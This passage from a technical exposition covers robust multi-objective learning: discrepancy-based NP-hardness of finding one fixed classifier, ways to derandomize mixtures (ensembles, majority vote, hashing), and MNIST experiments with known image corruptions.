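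If we drop one of the three pairs, leaving {1,2} and {2,3}, the labels plus, minus, plus solve the problem. Each remaining pair then has one plus and one minus, so the error is 50% on all four distributions. The general task is to label $n$ points so that each of several given sets contains as many pluses as minuses, or as nearly as possible. If plus counts as 1 and minus as −1, the imbalance of a set is the absolute value of the sum of its labels, and the largest imbalance is the discrepancy of the labelling. For a set of $s$ points with imbalance $b$, the larger of the errors on its two distributions is

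$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{b}{2s}.$$

For instance, if four of six points have the label plus, the imbalance is 2, and the classifier is wrong on two thirds of the draws from the all-minus distribution.

When every set is a pair, it is easy to check whether a perfectly balanced labelling exists by labelling one point, giving its partners the opposite label, and continuing until every point is labelled or a contradiction appears. The problem is hard for larger sets. Charikar, Newman and Nikolov proved in *Tight Hardness Results for Minimizing Discrepancy* (2011) that, for $n$ points and a number of sets proportional to $n$, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems with discrepancy zero from systems in which every labelling has a discrepancy of at least $c\sqrt{n}$, for some constant $c > 0$.

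Charikar and colleagues start their proof with sets of exactly four points. It was already known to be NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some labelling balances all the sets from collections in which every labelling leaves at least a fixed fraction of them unbalanced. But this only separates a discrepancy of 0 from one of 2. To widen the gap, they form large sets, each the union of about half of the small ones. If a labelling balances all the small sets, it also balances the unions. If it leaves many of them unbalanced, their imbalances might still cancel within a union, so the unions have to be chosen so that the imbalances can't cancel in all of them at once.

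Charikar and colleagues choose the unions with a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to each other. Multiplying $N$ numbers by an $N \times N$ Hadamard matrix makes the sum of their squares $N$ times as large. When a fixed fraction of the small sets are unbalanced, the squares of their imbalances add up to at least a constant times $N$. After the multiplication, the sum is at least a constant times $N^2$, so at least one of the $N$ results has absolute value at least a constant times $\sqrt{N}$. Replacing the −1s with 0s turns each row into a list of the small sets to include in a union, and changes only the constant. Small sets that share points would put some points into a union twice, so Charikar and colleagues first divide the small sets into a constant number of groups in which no two sets share a point, and treat each group separately.

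The gap cannot be much wider, because Joel Spencer proved in 1985 that $n$ sets on $n$ points always have a labelling with a discrepancy of at most a constant times $\sqrt{n}$. Nikhil Bansal found an efficient algorithm for finding such labellings in 2010. Charikar and colleagues rule out an efficient algorithm that does substantially better than this bound whenever a better labelling exists.

### From labellings to learning

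Larsen and colleagues turn any learning algorithm that outputs a good fixed classifier into a test for balanced labellings. Suppose the algorithm guarantees, with probability at least 2/3, a worst-case error within ε of the best in a class of classifiers. Given $n$ sets on $n$ points, the test has four steps:

1. Find $n$ inputs that the class can label in all $2^n$ possible ways, and match them to the points. For many classes, including linear classifiers with enough features, such inputs are easy to find.
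2. For each set, create one distribution that draws its inputs uniformly with the label plus, and another that does the same with the label minus.
3. Run the learning algorithm on the $2n$ distributions.
4. Apply the resulting classifier to the $n$ inputs and compute its error on every distribution.

If a perfectly balanced labelling exists, some classifier in the class produces it and has an error of 1/2 on every distribution. The learning algorithm's classifier then has a worst-case error of at most 1/2 + ε, with probability at least 2/3. If instead every labelling has a discrepancy of at least $c\sqrt{n}$, so does the labelling that the classifier produces, whatever its internal structure. No set has more than $n$ points, so by the formula above its worst-case error is at least

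$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c\sqrt{n}}{2n} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

When ε is smaller than $c/(2\sqrt{n})$, the worst-case error distinguishes the two cases. A fast learning algorithm whose classifiers were also fast to evaluate would therefore solve an NP-hard problem.

Because a learning algorithm may use randomness and sometimes fail, the conclusion requires a slightly different assumption from P ≠ NP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time, answering correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Larsen and colleagues assume that BPP differs from NP. Most researchers believe this, since they expect BPP to equal P and P to differ from NP. The theorem also has to cover evaluation time, because otherwise an algorithm could store the data during training and postpone the search for a balanced labelling until it had to make a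 prediction.

Finding one good classifier can be hard even when the oracle is fast. On the $n$ inputs in the proof, empirical risk minimization only has to give each input the label with more weight, which takes almost no time. The theorem also holds if the algorithm knows all the distributions exactly, so more data would not remove the hardness. Because the output need not be one of the oracle's classifiers, the theorem also covers rules that combine them, such as a majority vote. No fast rule of this kind can always give a fixed classifier with the guarantee of the randomized one.

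Requiring a fixed classifier from the original class also increases the amount of data needed. With $m$ distributions and a class of VC dimension $d$, randomized classifiers need on the order of $(d + m)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Larsen and colleagues cite a 2023 result that learners restricted to a single member of the class need on the order of $dm/\varepsilon^2$. For $d = 100$ and $m = 10$, these expressions equal $110/\varepsilon^2$ and $1{,}000/\varepsilon^2$. Their paper left open whether a fixed classifier from outside the class could be learned with the smaller number of examples, given unlimited computing time for combining the oracle's classifiers.

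### Hard instances and ordinary problems

NP-hardness rules out an algorithm that is fast and correct on every instance of a problem, but an algorithm may still work on nearly all the instances that come up in practice. An instance of an NP-hard problem can also have a good single solution. The set-packing example has one, and anyone who is shown it can check it immediately. In the example with three inputs and six distributions, no good fixed classifier exists, so no amount of computation would produce one. The reductions produce both kinds of instance, and telling them apart is hard in general.

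None of the proofs applies to a short list of objectives such as the four corruptions in the digit experiments. The reduction for Theorem 9 requires $k < m/4$, so no value of $k$ works when $m = 4$. Larsen and colleagues' construction uses two distributions per set, so four distributions correspond to two sets on two points, which have only four possible labellings to try.

In fact, the problem of choosing $k$ items under linear losses is tractable when the number of objectives is fixed. One can round the amount that each item adds to each loss down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/k$, go through the items one at a time, and record which combinations of total losses are possible with each number of chosen items. The rounding changes no loss by more than ε, so this finds a solution within ε of τ. There are about $(k/\varepsilon)^m$ combinations. For $k = 10$ and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million with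 four objectives, but $10^{80}$ with forty. (The method builds solutions item by item, so it is no help with neural networks. The lack of a hardness proof for four corruptions does not mean that a robust network is easy to find.)

The margin in the classification result is also small. Suppose there are 10,000 points and 10,000 sets, each containing half of the points. If an independent coin flip fixes each point's label, the probability is at least 95% that no set has an imbalance above 360. When this holds, the resulting classifier has a worst-case error of at most 0.536, while the best possible is 0.5. For sets this large, the hard part is removing the last few percentage points of error.

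An error of 50% is too high for a classifier to be useful, but Larsen and colleagues can adapt their proof to lower error rates by adding one easy input that every distribution draws most of the time. If the best achievable worst-case error is $p$, the hard part of the problem has at most $(cp/\varepsilon)^2$ points, where $c$ is at most 1. For $p = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is at most 25 points, and a computer can try all 34 million ways to label them. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it could be as many as 2,500 points, far too many to search exhaustively. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on how close to optimal the fixed classifier has to be.

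Inputs in applications are rarely as carefully arranged as those in a hardness proof. *Balancing Gaussian vectors in high dimension* (2019) notes that the standard guarantees for discrepancy treat the input as worst-case, and studies random inputs instead, motivated by controlled experiments. For sensor placement, there is direct evidence that the hardness results can be too pessimistic. Krause and colleagues ran SATURATE without the extra sensors that its guarantee requires, on 50 years of rainfall data from 167 locations in the Pacific Northwest, to minimize the largest remaining uncertainty at any location. SATURATE did far better than the greedy algorithm and about as well as the best of ten runs of a carefully tuned search method from geostatistics. It did better than that method with 30 or more sensors, and was five to ten times faster on larger problems. The comparison does not establish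 how far any of these placements were from the optimum. A longer article, *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues, 2008), extended the method to trade off worst-case against average performance.

The reduction for classification also depends on contradictory labels, since the same input is always labelled plus in one distribution and always minus in another. This can happen, for example, when groups of annotators disagree about which comments are offensive. But corrupting an image in the digit problem doesn't change its label, so a rotated 7 is still a 7. Larsen and colleagues noticed that their proof fails when all the distributions give each input the same label, and they used this condition to derandomize classifiers efficiently.

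## Cases in which a single solution can be obtained

The condition that Larsen and colleagues noticed, agreement about labels, is a property of the data. Other ways to replace a mixture with one fixed solution rely on the shape of the loss or allow a larger solution than the original problem does.

### Averaging predictions when the loss is convex

Suppose the solutions are predictors and each objective is an average over examples, $L_i(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(z,y) \sim D_i}[\ell(h(z), y)]$. Here $z$ is an input, $y$ is its label, and $\ell$ scores a single prediction. Theorem 3 of Chen, Lucier and colleagues concerns the ensemble $\bar h$, which outputs the average of the predictions of $h_1, \dots, h_T$, the predictors that Algorithm 1 recorded. If $\ell$ is convex in the prediction, this one fixed predictor has the same guarantee as the mixture:

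$$\max_i L_i(\bar h) \;\le\; \alpha\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{T}}.$$

The proof uses Jensen's inequality: the value of a convex function at an average is at most the average of its values. For a single example this gives

$$\ell\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_t(z),\, y\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \ell(h_t(z), y).$$

Averaging both sides over the examples of distribution $i$ gives $L_i(\bar h) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_t L_i(h_t)$. The right side is the mixture's expected loss on objective $i$, which Theorem 1 bounds.

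The condition holds for most training losses, including squared loss and cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose two networks give the correct digit probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their cross-entropies are 0.11 and 2.30, so choosing one of them with equal probability gives an expected loss of 1.20. Averaging their predictions gives the correct digit a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. This is higher than the first network's loss, but Jensen's inequality only guarantees that the ensemble's loss is no higher than the average loss of its members.

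Theorem 1 also assumes that losses never exceed 1, but cross-entropy has no upper limit. Cutting it off at 1 would make it non-convex. If every network gives every label a probability of at least 0.001, the loss is at most about 6.9, and dividing it by that maximum satisfies the assumption. The slack is then about 6.9 times as large in the original units.

Theorem 3 requires convexity only in the prediction, so the loss may depend on the network's weights in any way. The price is that the engineer has to average the networks' outputs and not their weights. Consider a network with one input $z$, two hidden units and the output

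$$v_1 \max(0, u_1 z) + v_2 \max(0, u_2 z).$$

With $(u_1, u_2, v_1, v_2) = (1, -1, 1, -1)$, the output is always $z$. Swapping the two hidden units gives the weights $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$, and the output is still $z$. But the average of the two sets of weights is zero everywhere, so the network with averaged weights outputs 0 for every input. Averaging the two outputs gives $z$, as it should. (In a linear model the two kinds of averaging are the same, and Corollary 2 of the 2017 paper covers such cases, where both the solution space and the losses are convex.)

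The ensemble usually lies outside the original class of networks. Chen, Lucier and colleagues describe it as a network with one extra layer, but it is also $T$ times as large because it contains all the recorded networks side by side. The linear program for shrinking mixtures makes the ensemble smaller. Jensen's inequality also holds for unequal weights, so with four distortions, an ensemble of at most four networks has a worst-case loss no higher than the worst expected loss of the full mixture.

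### Majority vote for classification errors

The share of wrong labels is not convex in the prediction, and an average of several labels is not a label. The natural substitute for averaging is a vote, whose share of wrong labels is at most twice the average share among the solutions it combines.

For an example $(z, y)$, let $q(z, y)$ be the probability that a classifier drawn from the mixture $P$ gets it wrong. If $q(z, y)$ is below 1/2, more than half of the vote goes to the correct label, so the vote is right. The vote can therefore only be wrong where $2q(z, y) \ge 1$, which means that its error on any single example, 0 or 1, is at most $2q(z, y)$. Averaging over distribution $i$ gives

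$$L_i(\text{vote}) \;\le\; 2\, \mathbb{E}_{(z,y) \sim D_i}[q(z,y)] \;=\; 2\, \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}[L_i(h)].$$

For every objective, the error of the vote is at most twice the expected error of the mixture, so the worst-case error of the vote is at most twice the worst expected error of the mixture. The bound also holds for ten digit classes if the label with the most votes wins. With four distortions and a worst expected error of 0.05, the vote has an error of at most 0.10 under every distortion. The bound for a single drawn classifier was 0.40 and held only with probability 1/2.

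The vote's error can be nearly twice the expected error when the classifiers make the same mistakes. If 51 of 100 classifiers misread the same tenth of the noisy images and the other 49 misread none, the expected error of a randomly chosen classifier on noisy images is 5.1%, but the vote misreads 10%. No other deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below two in general, because in the example with three inputs and six distributions, every fixed classifier has a worst-case error of 100% and the best mixture has 50%.

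The majority vote's guarantee of about twice the best error is consistent with the hardness results. In the basic hard instances the best error is 1/2, so the vote guarantees only an error of at most 1, which is always true. In the versions with lower error rates, the hard task is to get within a small ε of the best error $p$, while the vote guarantees only about $2p$. For example, if $p = 0.05$, guaranteeing an error of 0.10 is easy, but guaranteeing 0.051 may be intractable. If $p = 0$, twice the best error is also 0, and Larsen and colleagues note that majority voting works in that case.

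When an ensemble is trained with cross-entropy, its loss also bounds its error rate. If its most probable label is wrong, the correct label has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that example is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A worst-case cross-entropy of 0.1 therefore means that the ensemble mislabels at most 14.4% of the images under any distortion.

### When the distributions agree about labels

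A factor of two is large when the mixture's error is already too high. Larsen and colleagues remove this factor for two-class problems whose distributions are *label-consistent*, meaning that each input has the same label probabilities under every distribution. The distributions may still differ in how often each input occurs. Labels may be noisy, and the original class need not contain a classifier that produces the best labelling.

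Their idea is to fix the coin tosses in advance, one input at a time. If the mixture answers "plus" on some input with probability 0.7, the new classifier draws its answer for that input once, with the same probability, and then gives it forever. On average over these draws, its error on each distribution equals the mixture's expected error. The danger is that bad luck on a few common inputs moves the error far from that average. Given $k$ distributions, a target precision ε and a permitted failure probability δ, the algorithm therefore treats common inputs separately:

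1. Run a randomized learner until its mixture is within ε/2 of the best worst-case error in the class.
2. Draw $C \ln^2(\gamma)/\varepsilon^2$ labelled examples from each distribution, where $C$ is a large constant and $\gamma = Ck/(\varepsilon\delta)$.
3. For each input that occurs $n$ times in one of these samples, compute the difference between its shares of plus and minus labels. If the difference exceeds $\sqrt{\ln(\gamma)/n}$ in size, fix the more frequent label as the answer.
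4. For every other input, draw a classifier from the mixture and fix that classifier's answer.

As an illustration of step 3, suppose $C = 1$, with four distributions, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. An input that always has the same label gets a fixed answer after nine occurrences. An input whose label is plus 60% of the time needs about 225. If the labels split almost evenly, the algorithm may never fix an answer, but then the two answers are nearly equally good.

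The proof turns this last observation into a bound. Let $\beta_x$ be the probability that input $x$ has the label plus, minus 1/2, and let $D_i(x)$ be the probability of $x$ under distribution $i$. Choosing the worse label for $x$ instead of the better one raises the error on distribution $i$ by $2|\beta_x| D_i(x)$. The choices in step 4 are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that their total exceeds its mean by more than ε/2:

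$$\Pr[\text{excess} > \varepsilon/2] \;\le\; \exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2 \sum_x (2\beta_x D_i(x))^2}\right),$$

where the sum covers the inputs left for step 4. With high probability, step 3 has already dealt with every input for which $\beta_x^2 D_i(x)$ exceeds $\varepsilon^2/(8 \ln(4k/\delta))$ under some distribution, and has chosen the better label. For the remaining inputs, the sum is at most

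$$\sum_x 4\beta_x^2 D_i(x) \cdot D_i(x) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\ln(4k/\delta)} \sum_x D_i(x) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\ln(4k/\delta)}.$$

The probability of a large excess is then at most $\delta/(4k)$ for each distribution, so the probability of a large excess on any of the $k$ distributions is at most $\delta/4$. The final classifier's worst-case error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

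Label consistency matters in step 3. When the distributions agree, the better label for a common input is better under all of them, so fixing that label cannot hurt performance on any of them. In the hard instances, fixing any label would help one distribution and harm its opposite. In Larsen and colleagues' example with $k$ inputs, every single classifier fails completely on one distribution. But the distributions are label-consistent, so step 3 quickly finds the correct label for every input and the resulting classifier makes no errors.

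The extra data amounts to about $k/\varepsilon^2$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best randomized learners already need $(d + k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples for a class of VC dimension $d$, so in theory a deterministic classifier requires almost no more data. With the settings above, however, step 2 still draws about 800,000 examples from each distribution even if $C = 1$, and the proof requires a larger $C$.

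Storing a separate answer for every input would be impossible, since there are about $10^{1888}$ greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades. Larsen and colleagues instead use a hash function, which turns each input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. The new classifier answers plus if this number, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is below the mixture's probability of answering plus. The proof works as long as any $2\ln(4k/\delta)$ of the answers are independent, and for the settings above a polynomial with 12 random coefficients achieves this. The new classifier still has to run every classifier in the mixture to compute the mixture's probability of answering plus.

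### Deterministic predictors in 2026

Three papers from 2026 extend the idea of fixing random choices in advance, and show how much depends on inputs that occur often.

In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) study predictors that output probabilities. Such a predictor is calibrated if, for instance, 30% of the cases it assigns a probability of 0.3 turn out positive. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within each of many groups. To reach a calibration error of ε, randomized predictors need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples, while the best earlier deterministic ones needed about $1/\varepsilon^6$. For ε = 0.1, that is a thousand examples versus a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

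Fixing the random choices can fail even for ordinary calibration with two inputs. Suppose the inputs are equally common, the first is always negative, and the second is always positive. A randomized predictor predicts 1/3 for the first input with probability 2/3, and predicts 2/3 with probability 1/3. For the second input, it reverses these probabilities. It is perfectly calibrated, because a third of the cases with the prediction 1/3 are positive, and so are two thirds of the cases with the prediction 2/3. But any fixed choice between 1/3 and 2/3 for each input has a calibration error of at least 1/6.

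Noarov and Roth's algorithm produces a deterministic predictor from about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. It computes a confidence interval for each input, which gets narrower the more often the input has occurred, and restricts the randomized predictor to values near that interval. The amount of randomness left to fix therefore shrinks gradually as inputs become more common. Noarov and Roth show that simply estimating the correct probability for common inputs and fixing random choices for rare ones would leave a gap. With only $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples, accurate estimates are available only for inputs with a probability above about $\varepsilon$, while fixing the choices is safe for inputs with a probability below about $\varepsilon^3$.

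*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) applies similar steps to a problem closer to that of Larsen and colleagues. One classifier has to do nearly as well on each of several groups, such as patients of a certain age or at a certain clinic, as the best hypothesis for that group. All the groups come from the same data distribution, so an input has the same label probabilities in every group it belongs to, and label consistency is automatic.

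Okoroafor's method first trains a randomized classifier, then estimates which label has the lower expected loss for each input in a fresh sample. If one label is clearly better for an input, the method fixes that label. To handle the remaining inputs without assuming that there are finitely many, it sorts another sample in some computable order, such as alphabetical order, and uses the gaps between neighbouring sample points as cells. Each cell gets one random threshold, and the final classifier outputs plus if the randomized classifier would output plus with at least that probability.

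If the groups and hypotheses have VC dimensions $d_G$ and $d_H$, the whole procedure needs about $(d_G + d_H)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and Okoroafor proves that under mild conditions no learner can use substantially fewer. Making the classifier deterministic requires no further oracle calls. However, ε bounds a group's excess loss multiplied by the group's probability, so for ε = 0.01 a group that makes up 5% of the data may have an excess loss as large as 0.2. The deterministic classifier is also slow, because each prediction evaluates about $(d_G + d_H)^2/\varepsilon^4$ stored group-hypothesis pairs. For a total dimension of 10 and ε = 0.1, that is a million pairs, again ignoring constants and logarithms. A random draw would need only the square root of that number.

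The simplest version is in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, by Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026). They divide the inputs into pieces, each with probability at most γ, and draw an independent predictor from the mixture for each piece. For any fixed test with values between −1 and 1, the average result differs from the mixture's by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\gamma \ln(e/\delta)}$, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof again uses Hoeffding's inequality, since the squares of the pieces' probabilities add up to at most γ. Such a division exists essentially whenever no single input has a probability above γ. For more common inputs, they suggest estimating the average label directly and running the algorithm on the other inputs.

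They also explain why picking the best predictor from the mixture does not always work. In one of their constructions, every predictor after the first in the algorithm's sequence badly fails at least one of two calibration tests.

The same calculation applies to several distributions at once, even if they give the same input different labels. With four distributions, a permitted excess error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%, it is enough for every piece to have a probability of at most about 1/22,000 under each distribution. This is compatible with the hardness of classification because Larsen and colleagues' construction uses at most 2,500 inputs for the same precision, which makes them too common to meet this condition. Labels therefore need to be consistent only for inputs that occur often. Photographs hardly ever repeat exactly, so a mixture of photograph classifiers is easy to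 derandomize in this sense.

### Hashing, and what happens to similar inputs

Hashing was used for this purpose earlier, in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019), which studies how closely a fixed classifier can approximate a randomized one. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) describes a slightly simplified version of the method. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the randomized classifier outputs 1 on input $x$. The method sorts inputs into buckets, and a hash function assigns each bucket one of $K$ evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1. The fixed classifier outputs 1 if $f(x)$ is at least the threshold of the input's bucket.

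The hash function only has to make the thresholds of any *two* buckets independent. On average over hash functions, the share of inputs that get the answer 1 is within $1/K$ of the randomized classifier's share. The variance of that share is at most

$$\max_b \Pr[x \text{ is in bucket } b] \cdot \mathbb{E}[f(x)(1 - f(x))] + \frac{1}{K}.$$

If no bucket holds more than 0.01% of the inputs and there are a million thresholds, the standard deviation is at most about 0.005. If one bucket holds nearly all the inputs, the first term is about as large as it would be for a single coin toss.

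Cotter and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how well any fixed classifier can do. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, they explained that this bound and their tightest upper bound both go to zero as the randomness on common inputs does. The bounds use different measures of that randomness, which leaves a gap between them. Some lower bound must exist. For example, if one input makes up 20% of the data and the randomized classifier answers 1 on it half of the time, any fixed answer shifts that input's contribution to the share of 1s by 10 percentage points.

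Hashing may send similar inputs to different buckets, a drawback that these bounds don't capture. Suppose a lender's randomized classifier approves two nearly identical applicants with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. If their buckets differ, the hashed classifier in effect decides on each independently, so it approves one and rejects the other with a probability of about 50%. Wu and colleagues prove that this can happen to every pair in a dataset of any size, even when the randomized classifier gives similar inputs similar probabilities.

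Using one random threshold for everybody avoids the problem, since the two applicants then get different answers only if the threshold falls between 0.49 and 0.51. (Gnecco Heredia and colleagues used the same rule against adversarial attacks.) But if all applicants' probabilities are close to 0.5, a single threshold approves nearly everybody or nearly nobody, whereas the randomized classifier approves about half.

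A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) noted that in one of Cotter and colleagues' experiments, more buckets gave better results for group fairness but a less orderly classifier, and doubted that this trade-off was necessary. Cotter and colleagues replied that it was an open question how to construct more orderly classifiers with guarantees. Wu and colleagues answered it in part with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar inputs into the same bucket. If the randomized classifier satisfies

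$$|f(x) - f(x')| \;\le\; a\, d(x, x') + b$$

for a suitable measure of distance $d$, their fixed classifiers satisfy the same condition in expectation with $a + 1/2$ in place of $a$ and only a small addition to $b$. Their classifiers also stay close to the randomized classifier's overall results with high probability.

For the digit problem, an ensemble or a vote is therefore usually preferable to hashing, even though hashing matches the mixture's error rate more closely in the worst case. A hashed classifier could switch its label for an image from 7 to 1 after an invisible change to one pixel. Hashing also saves no computation, because computing $f(x)$ requires running all the networks.

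### Larger sets

When the solutions are sets and the rewards are monotone, the easiest way to combine them is to take their union. Corollary 5 of the 2017 paper applies this to the $T$ sets of $k$ elements that Algorithm 1 returns when it uses the greedy algorithm as its oracle. With the step size η = ε and $T = \ln(m)/(\tau\varepsilon^2)$ calls, the union $S^*$ satisfies

$$\min_i f_i(S^*) \;\ge\; \Big(1 - \frac{1}{e} - 2\varepsilon\Big)\tau, \qquad |S^*| \;\le\; \frac{k \ln m}{\tau \varepsilon^2}.$$

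Adding elements never lowers a monotone reward, so the union's value on each reward is at least that of each of the $T$ sets, and hence at least their average. The rest follows from the guarantee for the mixture, where the slack $\ln(m)/(\eta T)$ is now $\varepsilon\tau$.

The union's size is a serious drawback. With $k = 10$, ten rewards, τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the union may have about 4,600 elements for a guaranteed reward of 0.216. The simpler method of running the greedy algorithm once for each reward and combining the results uses at most 100 elements. It guarantees at least 63% of τ on every reward, or 0.316, because the best set for a single reward is worth at least τ on that reward. With these values of τ and ε, the size bound in Corollary 5 is smaller than this method's only when there are more than about 1,450 rewards. The returned sets may overlap heavily, so the union could be much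 smaller than the bound. But with few rewards, Corollary 5 is mainly of theoretical interest, and SATURATE is a more direct method when extra elements are allowed.

### Experiments on influence in networks

Algorithm 1 can also return a good single set without any such device. The earlier experiments on reaching nodes in a network give some evidence of how often it does. Chen, Lucier and colleagues produced the random versions of each base network by keeping every link with a fixed probability. The experiment called Wikipedia A used a base network of 7,115 nodes and 103,689 links, and ten random versions that each kept about 1% of the links. Each solution was a set of ten starting nodes. Wikipedia B used the same base network with other settings. The two "Complete" experiments started from a network of 100 nodes in which every node links to every other.

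They compared Algorithm 1, with 200 rounds, against three baselines. The first runs the greedy algorithm on each version of the network separately and draws one of the resulting sets at random. The second runs it once on the plain average of all versions, which yields a single set. The third runs it on 200 randomly perturbed averages and draws one of those sets. The perturbations were as large, on average, as the weight changes in Algorithm 1, so this baseline tests whether the multiplicative weights add anything beyond variety. The table shows the expected number of nodes reached in the worst version, averaged over ten runs:

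| Method | Wikipedia A | Wikipedia B | Complete A | Complete B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate greedy sets | 56.6 | 35.8 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| One greedy set for the average | 82.3 | 46.6 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Greedy sets for perturbed averages | 83.4 | 48.9 | 22.0 | 10.1 |
| Algorithm 1 | 94.3 | 66.4 | 36.3 | 17.9 |

Algorithm 1 beat the best baseline in all four experiments, by 13% on Wikipedia A and by 36%, 65% and 59% in the other three. The differences were statistically significant. On Complete A, the set that was best on average reached only about three nodes in its worst case. Random perturbations did clearly worse than Algorithm 1, so the direction of the weight changes matters, not just the variety of the sets.

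These numbers are for mixtures, except in the second row. We can estimate the value of Algorithm 1's best single set by multiplying the algorithm's values by the average ratios given earlier for that set, which gives roughly 94 nodes on Wikipedia A, 57 on Wikipedia B and 9 on Complete B. By this estimate, the best single set beat the single greedy set for the average in all three experiments. It also beat both randomized baselines on the Wikipedia network, but did worse than both on Complete B.

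Chen, Lucier and colleagues consider the Wikipedia results more representative of real networks, because the complete network is artificially small. The experiments did not include a method designed to find one robust set, such as SATURATE. They also measured influence on the same random versions of the network that the algorithm had optimized for, so they don't show how the sets would perform on new versions.

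## Training neural networks on several known corruptions

For the corrupted digits, Chen, Lucier and colleagues used ordinary network training as the oracle. Let $c_i(z)$ be the image $z$ after corruption $i$, let $h(z; \theta)$ be the prediction of a network with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the cross-entropy. Each corruption then defines one objective,

$$L_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)}\big[\ell(h(c_i(z); \theta),\, y)\big],$$

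which is the network's average loss on the training images with corruption $i$. The oracle trains a network on a weighted mixture of the corruptions. Each corruption can be any program that turns one image into another, because the method only needs its output.

### Two ways to train on a mixture

Chen, Lucier and colleagues built the oracle in two ways. The Hybrid method applies exactly one corruption to each training image, choosing it at random with the current weights as probabilities, and trains a network on the result. The Composite method makes $m$ copies of the training set, one for each corruption. Each training step takes a batch of original images, runs all $m$ corrupted versions of them through the same network, and adjusts the parameters to lower the weighted sum of the losses.

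Both methods aim to minimize $\sum_i w_i L_i(\theta)$, but the Hybrid method's steps are noisier. Let $G_i$ be the slope of the loss in one parameter for a random image with corruption $i$, and let $\bar G = \sum_i w_i G_i$. The Composite method uses $\bar G$, while the Hybrid method uses $G_I$ for a randomly drawn corruption $I$. The two have the same mean, but

$$\mathrm{Var}(G_I) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar G) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i (G_i - \bar G)^2\Big].$$

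For example, if an image has slopes of 1, 1, 1 and 5 under four equally weighted corruptions, the Composite method always uses their average, 2. The Hybrid method uses 1 three times out of four and 5 otherwise. The difference matters most for corruptions with little weight. In a batch of 100 images, the Hybrid method applies a corruption with a weight of 0.02 to two images on average, and sometimes to none. The Composite method applies it to all 100 and multiplies the resulting losses by 0.02.

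The price is computation. With four corruptions, each Composite step processes four times as many images as a Hybrid step.

### The 2017 experiment

Chen, Lucier and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They used four sets of four corruptions, and the first item in each set was the unaltered image:

| Set | The other three corruptions |
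|---|---|
| Background | Light grey tint; gradient; checkerboard |
| Shrink | 25% narrower; 25% shorter; both |
| Pixel | Random change to each pixel, between −0.15 and −0.05; between −0.05 and 0.05; between 0.05 and 0.15 |
| Mixed | Checkerboard; 25% narrower and shorter; pixel changes between −0.15 and −0.05 |

Pixel values range from 0 to 1. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The paper gives the networks 576 inputs, although an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784, and doesn't explain the difference. Each call to the oracle trained a network for 500 steps on batches of 100 images, or 50,000 images in total, slightly less than one pass through the training set of 55,000. Each of the ten runs made $T = 50$ calls.

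There were three baselines. The first trains all 50 networks on a single corruption, and the table below shows the best of the four possible choices. The second, "even split", trains about a quarter of the networks on each corruption. The third uses the Hybrid method but keeps every weight at 1/4. The score is the worst expected loss of a network drawn at random from the 50, measured in cross-entropy and averaged over the ten runs:

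| Method | Background | Shrink | Pixel | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single corruption | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Even split | 28.35 | 11.54 | 1.93 | 9.92 |
| Uniform weights | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Hybrid | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Composite | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

(A figure caption in the paper defines the score as a *minimum* over corruptions. This is presumably a slip, since a network trained on a single corruption should do well on that one, and its smallest loss would hardly be as high as 8.85.)

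The Composite method had the lowest loss on every set, followed by the Hybrid method, and Chen, Lucier and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. But the first two baselines are very weak. On three of the four sets, both have a higher loss than a program that ignores the image and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, which has a cross-entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. A network would have an average loss of 28.35 if it gave the correct digit a probability of about one in two trillion on every image, so networks trained on one background must have been almost certain of wrong answers on another.

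Uniform weights are therefore the only strong baseline, and comparing them with the Hybrid method isolates the adversary's effect, because only the weights differ. Replacing uniform weights with the adversary's lowered the loss by 33% on the Background set, 15% on the Shrink set, 7% on the Mixed set and under 1% on the Pixel set. The adversary seems to help when some corruptions are much harder than others, which is less true of the mild pixel changes.

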